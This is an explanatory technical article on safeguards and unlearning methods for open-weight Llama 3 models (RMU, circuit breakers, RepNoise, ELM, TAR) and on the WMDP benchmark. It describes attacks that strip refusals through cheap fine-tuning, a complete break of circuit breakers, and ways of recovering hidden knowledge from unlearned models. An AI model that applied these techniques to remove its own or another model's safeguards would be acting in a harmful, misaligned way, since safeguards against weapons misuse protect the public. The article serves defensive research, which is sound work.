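# Tamper-resistant safeguards and unlearning methods built on Llama 3 weights

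## Safeguards that must survive release of the weights

A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Models released this way are called open-weight, and they include Llama 3, a family of models that Meta began releasing in April 2024.

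Once developers publish a model's weights, they lose most of their means of preventing misuse. A small, young research field is trying to build safeguards that still work after tampering. A safeguard here is a property trained into the weights to prevent harmful use, and tampering means changing the weights or the model's internal activations, not just its prompts. Much of this research tries unlearning, which is training intended to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 open technical challenges and describes research on safety tools specific to open weights as limited.

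A company that serves a model over the internet can screen each request and answer with a second model, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, ban users, and retrain the model when a weakness turns up. All of this depends on requests passing through the company's machines, which they don't when someone runs a downloaded copy.

The Llama 3 files include very little of that protection. Meta (2024) released the models alongside Llama Guard 2, which classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and Code Shield, which filters insecure code. It also recommended that developers check all inputs and outputs. Both tools are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The license forbids weapons development, among many other uses. If a user breaches it, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. But the license also lets users modify the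 weights and distribute the modified version, and Meta has no technical way to detect a breach on a private machine or enforce the deletion.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tampering, sorts defenses by the stage at which they act. Defenses that act during a customer's fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, work only if the developer controls the fine-tuning. A developer who releases the weights gives up that control and can rely only on defenses applied before release.

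### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

During training, the model reads text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the prediction error. For a single token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The gradient gives, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and at what rate. A gradient step then slightly changes all the trainable weights at once in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many times.

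Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge, including hazardous knowledge. Meta reports that it pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and that the version with 8 billion parameters (8B) took 1.3 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Meta also adds the safety mitigations at this stage, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on the family, although it had already filtered some unsafe websites out of the pretraining data. The finished assistant has "Instruct" in its name, as in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

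Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset, and it uses the same machinery. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each of the *m* examples consists of a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the desired answer *a*. The formula is the same whatever the answers contain, so a developer's safety training and an attacker's removal of it can be the same operation on different data. Training makes the model more likely to refuse if the answers are refusals, and more likely to comply with harmful requests if the answers do so.

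Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes much less. It freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product, so that the layer uses *W*₀ + *BA*. For a *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, with *r* very small. If *W*₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* is 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by about two thirds. After training, the user can merge *BA* into *W*₀, which leaves an ordinary set of weights.

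Several defenses act on the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer such as Llama 3 keeps for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum. In Llama 3 8B the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A developer can train the model so that hazardous text produces useless vectors at intermediate layers, but an attacker who holds the weights can read and alter the same vectors.

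### How little it takes to remove refusals

The standard safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested whether these refusals survive fine-tuning in Llama-2-7b-Chat, from the generation before Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, whereas safety tuning had used thousands or millions of data points. This largely removed the refusals, even for harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened refusals, though less.

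Other groups got similar results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) collects several of them. One study needed 100 malicious examples to remove a model's guardrails, another removed GPT-4's with 340, and a third used LoRA to remove them easily and cheaply from Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The examples may teach the model almost nothing new. On this reading, the model could already produce the answers after pretraining, post-training made it less likely to give them, and a few gradient steps make it more likely again. The spread to unseen requests is consistent with this. If this reading is right, adding more refusal data of the same kind won't help much.

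### The threat model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024), which introduced the defense TAR, describes the problem as a game in which the defender moves once. The defender applies a safeguard *G* and releases the weights θ_G. The attacker has unrestricted access to these weights and changes them into new weights θ′_G. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if a chosen safety score stays high for θ′_G across a broad range of strong attacks. The released model must also keep a high score on general capability, because overwriting the weights with noise would defeat every attack but make the model useless.

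The attacker has the advantage of acting after the safeguard is fixed, and can try many settings and keep whichever works. Modified weights are as easy to copy as the originals, so many people can use the result of one successful attack.

The defender has a chance because the attacker's compute is limited. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of this limit, and assume the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards from scratch. This part of the definition is weak because even one hundredth of the pretraining compute for Llama 3 8B would be 13,000 GPU-hours, and a safeguard that holds for 500 steps may fail well below that.

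Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises while the model keeps most of its general capability. In their main experiments, they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on a general-knowledge test. Without such a limit, an attack could count as successful even if it produced a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. They also include accidental tampering, where someone fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose and unknowingly erodes the safeguard.

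Tests that only vary the prompt cannot measure whether safeguards survive tampering. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta's reported red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behavior) of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, even though Meta planned to release the weights.

### Refusing and not knowing

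Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has, while knowledge restriction tries to leave the model unable to answer at all. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that knowledge restriction is inherently safer because there is no knowledge for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) to extract. An attacker who fine-tunes the model would have to put the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning, rather than just make the model less likely to refuse.

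That holds only if the knowledge is gone. A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something stops it from using knowledge it still has, and its answers alone won't show which. Li and colleagues were thinking mainly of closed models, whose providers can always repeat the unlearning just before serving them. They state that their approach does not address relearning in open models.

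Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's performance should stay the same. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set, with each passage at most 512 tokens long. The two sets total at most about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 15 trillion in pretraining, so this kind of unlearning safeguard is a light edit to the model. Researchers also use both terms for the test questions that measure what the model has lost and kept.

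### What WMDP and MMLU measure

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues built at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked every one.

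The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public quiz on how to build weapons would help attackers. They cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind, and the team removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

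Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy, but only in biology. The private questions are also quiz questions, so they don't measure whether the model lets a person do something they couldn't do without it.

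Unlearning researchers use MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, to check whether a safeguard has damaged the model's other abilities. If WMDP and MMLU scores fall together, the safeguard has mostly made the model worse overall. MMLU can miss damage to the model's ability to hold a conversation, because answering only requires picking a letter. When Che and colleagues applied an unlearning method called gradient difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its MMLU score fell from 64% to 52%, while its score on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation, fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10.

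Tamirisa and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no added safeguard. Their scores are the reference points for post-attack accuracy, which is the score on the forget topic after tampering. The question counts come from *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper.

| Domain | WMDP questions | Undefended score | Points above guessing | MMLU score, related subjects left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
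| Biology | 1,273 | 70.5% | 45.5 | 67.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 47.8% | 22.8 | 68.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 46.4% | 21.4 | 68.2% |

A safeguard's effect is easiest to measure in biology, because the undefended model's scores in chemistry and cybersecurity are only about half as far above chance. The chemistry test has 408 questions, so sampling alone gives its score a standard error of about 2.5 points. Scores also depend on the test setup. Che and colleagues report an MMLU score of 64% for the same undefended model that Meta reports at 68.4%, so a gap of a few points between two papers may not reflect a real difference.

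### Why the evidence comes from Llama 3 8B

WMDP appeared in March 2024, a month before Llama 3, and Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral. Llama-3-8B-Instruct soon became the common test bed. Its license allows modification, its architecture is standard, and it was unusually capable for its size. In Meta's comparison of the instruction-tuned models, it scored 68.4% on MMLU, against 34.1% for Llama 2 7B. A more capable model is a better test of unlearning because it has more knowledge of subjects such as biology to remove.

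Size probably mattered as much. At two bytes per weight, the 8B model takes up 16 gigabytes and the 70B model 140 gigabytes, while the 405B model, which Meta added in July 2024, takes up 810 gigabytes. Training a model takes several times more memory than storing it, and a serious study trains many models. Che and colleagues, for example, attacked 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Later groups had reason to use the same model so that their results would be comparable, and the five defended models in the main TamperBench comparison are all variants of it.

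Almost all the evidence concerns the 8B models, with some tests on a 70B model and very little on anything the size of the 405B. These models differ considerably in capability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, of 48.3% for the 8B model, 66.4% for the 70B and 73.3% for the 405B. The open models whose misuse would matter most are also newer, and Hossain and colleagues put the leading ones only several months behind the best closed models.

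It isn't obvious whether larger models are easier or harder to protect. A larger model has more hazardous knowledge to remove and may relearn it from fewer examples, but each attack on it also costs more. For refusal training, at least, size gave no protection in the previous generation, since cheap LoRA fine-tuning worked on Llama 2 70B as well as on the smaller versions.

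## Unlearning by changing a model's internal representations

The simplest way to make a model forget a text is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. It changes the weights to raise the loss, −log *p*, on the forget set, so the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) argued for this method because it needs only examples of the unwanted text, it takes about as much compute as fine-tuning, and a large model has enough capacity to withstand updates that would ruin a small one.

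The argument from capacity turned out to be weak. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss has no upper limit. It reaches 13.8 when the probability *p* is one in a million, and it keeps growing as *p* nears zero. Training therefore has no end point, and it can raise the loss by making any other token more likely, even a nonsensical one. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested gradient ascent on its own and reported a "catastrophic collapse", in which the model quickly lost all general usefulness and produced gibberish.

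The usual repair is gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

Both terms are next-token losses, and β sets how strongly the model should forget. The retain term holds back the collapse, but the forget term still has no limit. In tests by Che and colleagues, this method severely lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's conversation score on MT-Bench. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with LLMU, the gradient-ascent method from *Large Language Model Unlearning*. It left Zephyr-7B unable to hold a conversation, with its MT-Bench score falling from 7.33 to 1.00, but the model kept most of its biology knowledge, and its WMDP biology score fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%.

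Most of the methods that followed in 2024 act on the residual stream instead. They train the model to move its vectors for hazardous text toward a definite target, so the loss has a minimum and training can converge.

### RMU

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in the same paper as WMDP. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. It feeds the same passages to both and compares their residual streams at one chosen layer. If *h*(*t*) is the trained model's vector for token *t* and *h*₀(*t*) the frozen model's, the loss is

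$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the tokens in each set, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between two vectors. RMU draws the unit vector **u** at random before training and then holds it fixed. The number *c* sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

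Suppose the residual stream had three entries instead of thousands. Let **u** be (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and *c* be 6, so the target *c***u** is (4, 2, 4). The frozen model represents a token from a virology paper as (1, −1, 0). The model being trained starts out identical to the frozen one, so the forget term is initially (1 − 4)² + (−1 − 2)² + (0 − 4)² = 34 and the retain term is 0.

After some training, the virology token has moved to (3, 2, 3), and the forget term is down to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. But the same weight changes have shifted a token from a Wikipedia article from (2, 0, 1) to (2.1, 0, 0.9), which makes the retain term 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so this small drift adds 24 to the loss. The total is 26, not much better than the original 34. If further training brings the Wikipedia token back to (2.01, 0, 0.99), the drift contributes only 0.24 and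 the total falls to 2.24. The loss is therefore lowest when hazardous tokens have moved a long way and ordinary tokens have hardly moved.

In the example, the virology vector grew from length 1.4 to length 4.7. This growth seems to matter more than the direction. An earlier version of the method steered hazardous text toward a "novice-like" direction, but Li and colleagues found that the increase in length produced the effect, so they replaced the direction with a random one. Their experiments suggest that later layers process such large vectors poorly. Every hazardous token also has the same target, so these tokens become harder to distinguish in later layers as training moves their vectors closer to it. The model then outputs gibberish, such as a string of line breaks with an occasional "The".

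RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, and within them only the MLP blocks, where Li and colleagues think the model encodes knowledge. The biology forget set consisted of papers that the writers of the WMDP questions had drawn on, but not the questions themselves. On Zephyr-7B, the biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Results were similar on the larger Yi-34B and Mixtral. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

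The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, and scores for college biology and college computer science held up, but scores for virology and computer security fell sharply, even though the MMLU questions on those two subjects cover introductory material. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gives RMU little information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets closer to each topic, but RMU worked better without them, because text close to the forget set can teach the model what it is supposed to forget.

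RMU also needs careful tuning. The best value of *c* was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant, adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the original vector's length. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both versions as baselines. Random mapping, the first stage of the defense TAR, is closely related to RMU.

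### Adding a simulated attacker to RMU

RMU trains on hazardous text as the model ordinarily represents it, but someone who holds the weights can change those representations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added an attacker to the training loop. For each hazardous passage *x*, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the residual stream, just before the RMU layer, that makes the model as good as possible at predicting the passage:

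$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log p(x \mid h + \delta)$$

The limit ε keeps the perturbation δ* small. With δ* applied, the usual RMU step trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text toward *c***u**. The model thus learns to redirect these activations even when something pushes them back toward the hazardous knowledge. Retain passages are not perturbed.

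Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU with and without latent adversarial training on Zephyr-7B, using a very small fine-tuning attack with two passages from the forget set. The attack raised the biology score to 50.3% for plain RMU and 43.0% for RMU with latent adversarial training. Averaged over RMU and a form of gradient ascent, and over biology and cybersecurity, the attack closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it. Adding latent adversarial training lowered RMU's MMLU score by 1.2 points. The evidence that it makes RMU in particular more resistant is weak, because each figure averages only three training runs and the standard errors on the two biology scores are 5.8 and 7.4 points, about as large as the difference between the scores.

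The same experiments suggest that output-based unlearning has problems besides an unbounded loss. Their version of gradient ascent used a loss based on log(1 − *p*), which levels off as *p* approaches zero, but it still lowered the score on AGIEval, a test built from human exams, from 39.5% to 30.2%. RMU lowered it to 35.8%.

### Representation rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful behavior in general. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), is meant to interrupt a model once it starts producing a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. They found that RMU's loss didn't converge in this setting, so they dropped the random target. RR instead turns each harmful vector until it is at right angles to the original:

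$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\, h(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert$$

Here *x*ₛ is harmful text and *x*ᵣ is text to retain. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative beyond that. The maximum stops the training from pushing the vectors past a right angle. During training, the weight *c*ₛ falls by half while *c*ᵣ rises from zero until the two are equal, so the early steps mostly break harmful representations and the later ones increasingly protect the representations of retained text.

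For the virology token, whose original vector is (1, −1, 0), the loss is zero if the new vector is (1, 1, 0), (5, 5, 2) or (0, 0, 9). RR therefore doesn't constrain the new vector's length and only loosely constrains its direction. In practice the vectors often grew much longer anyway, as they do under RMU.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, which makes it hard to elicit the harmful representations that representation rerouting (RR) needs. Zou and colleagues solved this by training on harmful answers with the requests removed. They put ordinary conversations and examples of correct refusals in the retain set. They trained LoRA matrices rather than the full weights.

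Representation rerouting (RR) cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over nine kinds of attack and harmful requests with no attack. The Llama model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00, but its refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Some attacks manipulated vectors inside the model, but none fine-tuned it. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the input vectors. Researchers have since tested RR as a refusal safeguard, and Che and colleagues tested it as a way to unlearn WMDP biology in a comparison of eight methods.

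### RepNoise

RMU and RR were not designed to withstand fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from that threat: the attacker has the weights, and the defense succeeds if a harmful model takes more training steps than the attacker can afford. Their method, RepNoise, has a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

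Without its noise term, the RepNoise loss is gradient difference, with harmless text as the retain set and harmful text as the forget set. The noise term measures how far the model's vectors for harmful text, as a group, are from Gaussian noise. RepNoise applies this term layer by layer, whereas RMU pushes the vectors for all hazardous tokens toward one fixed point at one layer.

Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term by treating an attack as a path through the space of possible weights. The attacker's chance of reaching a harmful model in a given number of steps depends on the initial loss on harmful data and the strength of the gradients along the path. Using a simplified approximation of this probability, they derive that it is lowest when the model's internal vectors carry as little information as possible about the harmful text they came from. Vectors that look exactly like noise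 carry none. Gradient ascent can make harmful outputs unlikely while leaving that information in place, and fine-tuning can then use it again.

Rosati and colleagues' main test supports this for one kind of attack. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and scored its answers with a harmfulness classifier. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, while the score of the model with RepNoise rose from 0.05 to 0.12. A model trained without the noise term ended at 0.77, no better than the undefended model. They claim this protection only against attack data from the same distribution as the data used for the defense. They also measured willingness to give harmful answers, not expert knowledge, so the test provides little evidence about unlearning.

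### Erasure of language memory

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, went back to the model's outputs but gave them a sensible target. Their method, erasure of language memory (ELM), uses the fact that a model predicts different text depending on who is supposed to have written it. For each hazardous passage, the frozen original model predicts the next token three times: with no introduction, with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert in the topic, and with one that presents the writer as a novice. ELM combines the predictions into a target:

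$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a correct technical term and a vague word. The plain model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the "expert" 0.8 and 0.2, and the "novice" 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and the vague word 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.09 and 0.91. ELM then trains the model to match this distribution on hazardous text and its original distribution on other text. For smaller models, ELM adds a third loss term that trains on passages generated from the target distribution, so that the model still writes readable text about the erased topic.

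ELM trains LoRA matrices in the early layers. Its loss has no term for the residual stream, but training still changes it. On Zephyr-7B, hazardous text produced vectors of unusual length in the early layers under both ELM and RMU. The lengths returned to normal by the middle layers under ELM but stayed abnormal through the last layer under RMU. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this persistence explains RMU's incoherent output.

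They also applied RMU and RepNoise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives a comparison on one model:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| RepNoise | 59.9% | 44.1% | 60.1% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.7 | 7.4 |

ELM removed the most targeted knowledge and lost the least general knowledge. It did about as well on Llama-3-70B, where the biology score fell from 82.4% to 32.1%. But ELM's developers ran this comparison, and RMU did much worse in it than Li and colleagues had found on three other models. Poor tuning may be part of the reason, since the best *c* varies so much between models.

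The last column measures how hard it is for a second model to predict the text that each model writes when asked about the erased topics. Lower scores are meant to indicate more fluent text. On Zephyr-7B, ELM scored 10.9 and RMU 24.8, which supports the claim that ELM is more fluent. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, RMU scored lower than both ELM and the original model. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a low score doesn't guarantee good writing.

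### What the losses leave open

All of these losses depend on the model's activations or outputs on the training text, and none has a term for what the weights store, so a model can satisfy them while keeping its facts. An RMU model can do this if its edited layers recognize hazardous text and add a vector large enough to drown out everything else. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes similar behavior in RMU models, which are highly sensitive to keywords and distort the vectors for all tokens after a hazardous concept appears. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal study of Zephyr-7B, removing the added vector recovered about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score.

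Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick the right WMDP answer from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide the information. But the probes use only the activations, which RMU scrambles by design. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that RMU, because it edits just three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

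The other methods have the same gap. RR accepts any vector at right angles to the original, including one that later layers could learn to use. The theory behind RepNoise concerns information in the activations, which can disappear while the weights that would use it barely change. ELM trains a model to write like a novice, which it can learn to do without losing the knowledge it would need to write like an expert. Gandikota and colleagues warn that ELM, their method, could create a false sense of security, since a model may retain harmful knowledge that their tests don't detect.

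## How tampering-attack-resistant training works

RMU, representation rerouting and ELM all train the model that the developer will release, but an attacker can fine-tune that model and recover the suppressed knowledge. TAR (tampering attack resistance) includes the fine-tuned model in its training objective. The defender repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on text from the forbidden topic, measures how well the copy predicts such text, and updates the original weights to make the same attack less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues posted the method in August 2024, and a revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025.

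Sheshadri and colleagues also trained against a simulated attacker, but theirs could only make small changes to the model's activations. TAR's attacker changes the weights, as a real attacker would.

### Self-destructing models

The idea comes from work on much smaller models. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to train a model that stays useful for permitted tasks but gives an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They measured the head start as

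$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n)\big)$$

Here *D*ₙ is a set of *n* training examples for the harmful task, *f* is a way of fine-tuning on them, and *M* is the resulting performance. The first term is the best performance an attacker can reach from the released weights θ, and the second is the best from random weights. If the difference is zero or less, the released weights give the attacker no advantage. This would be an extremely demanding standard for a large language model, since starting from random weights means repeating pretraining.

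Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has one training loop inside another. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for *K* steps. The outer loop then updates the weights from which the inner loop started:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell_{\text{desired}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{harmful},k} \Big)$$

The first loss is for a task the model should stay good at. The second is the loss on the harmful task after *k* steps of the simulated attack, and the minus sign means that the update is meant to increase it. η sets the size of the update. MLAC also trains the attacker's learning rate and output layer, so that the model is trained against a capable attacker.

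MLAC uses meta-learning to search for starting weights from which a model learns one particular task badly. Meta-learning usually searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly. The standard example is MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017).

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, using a dataset of professional biographies. The model was supposed to keep identifying people's professions but be no help in identifying their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They let an attacker make 50 fine-tuning attempts with different settings, and repeated this search six times.

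The attacker did about as well with the MLAC model as with random weights, however much data was available. An older method, which removes information about gender from the model's representations without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no protection against fine-tuning. The length of the simulated attack also mattered, and 16 simulated steps were enough to keep the attacker's performance near that of random weights, although the real attacker could take up to 1,000 steps.

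That result is strong, but it comes from a very easy version of the problem, with a tiny model and a harmful task that had only two possible answers. Each token Llama 3 generates can be any of 128,256, and its knowledge of biology can be used for more tasks than anyone can list in advance.

### Stage one: random mapping

TAR starts by applying an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use random mapping, which trains the model to replace its representations of text on the forbidden topic with noise:

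$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{TR}}} \Big[ 1 - \big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\, r(x)\big)\big| \Big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

*D*_TR is the text on the forbidden topic, and *D*_retain is the retain set. *h*_θ(*x*) denotes the residual-stream vectors of the model with weights θ, and *r*(*x*) contains a random target vector for each token. A hash function maps each token to its target, so a given token keeps the same target throughout training. The last term is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set.

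In the RMU example, the virology token's original vector was (1, −1, 0). If its random target is (2, 1, 2), the cosine between them is 1/(1.41 × 3) = 0.24, so the token contributes 0.76 to the loss. If training moves the vector to (3, 1, 3), the cosine rises to 0.99 and the contribution falls to 0.01. A vector of (−3, −1, −3) would give the same contribution, since the formula uses the cosine's absolute value.

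Unlike RMU, random mapping gives each token its own direction, applies the loss at every layer and doesn't constrain the length of the activations. The targets also don't depend on context, so a token such as "cell" has the same target whether the passage is about viruses or batteries. A model that matched its targets exactly would therefore have very little information about the preceding words to predict the next one from.

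For biology, the text on the forbidden topic combined 7,558 passages that another language model had labeled as cell biology with about 54,000 passages from a general biology dataset. The safeguard therefore suppresses a good deal of ordinary biology along with anything hazardous.

### Stage two: a simulated attack inside each training step

Random mapping alone gives way to fine-tuning about as easily as other unlearning methods do. The second stage therefore solves this problem:

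$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}}\big) \Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

𝒜_train is the set of simulated attacks, and attack(θ) is the weights an attack produces when it starts from θ. The tamper-resistance loss ℒ_TR is low when the attacked model is still bad at the forbidden topic. λ_TR and λ_retain weight the two terms, and were set to 4 and 1 in the main experiments. The first term is computed on the model after the attack, while the second uses the model before the attack because ordinary users will run the model as released.

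The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the next-token loss again. The second penalizes changes to the residual stream on retain text, measured against the model with weights θ_G₀ from the end of stage one. RMU's retain loss penalizes the same kind of change, but measures it against the original, undefended model.

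One pass through the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Pick an attack from the collection. For biology there were six, which differed in their training text and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune the current model with it for 64 steps.
3. At points along the way, measure ℒ_TR on a batch of text from the forbidden topic that the attack doesn't train on, and add up the gradients.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack. Update them with the summed gradients and the gradient of the retain loss.

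TAR repeats this 750 times and throws away the attacked weights each time. Only the updates in the last step reach the released model.

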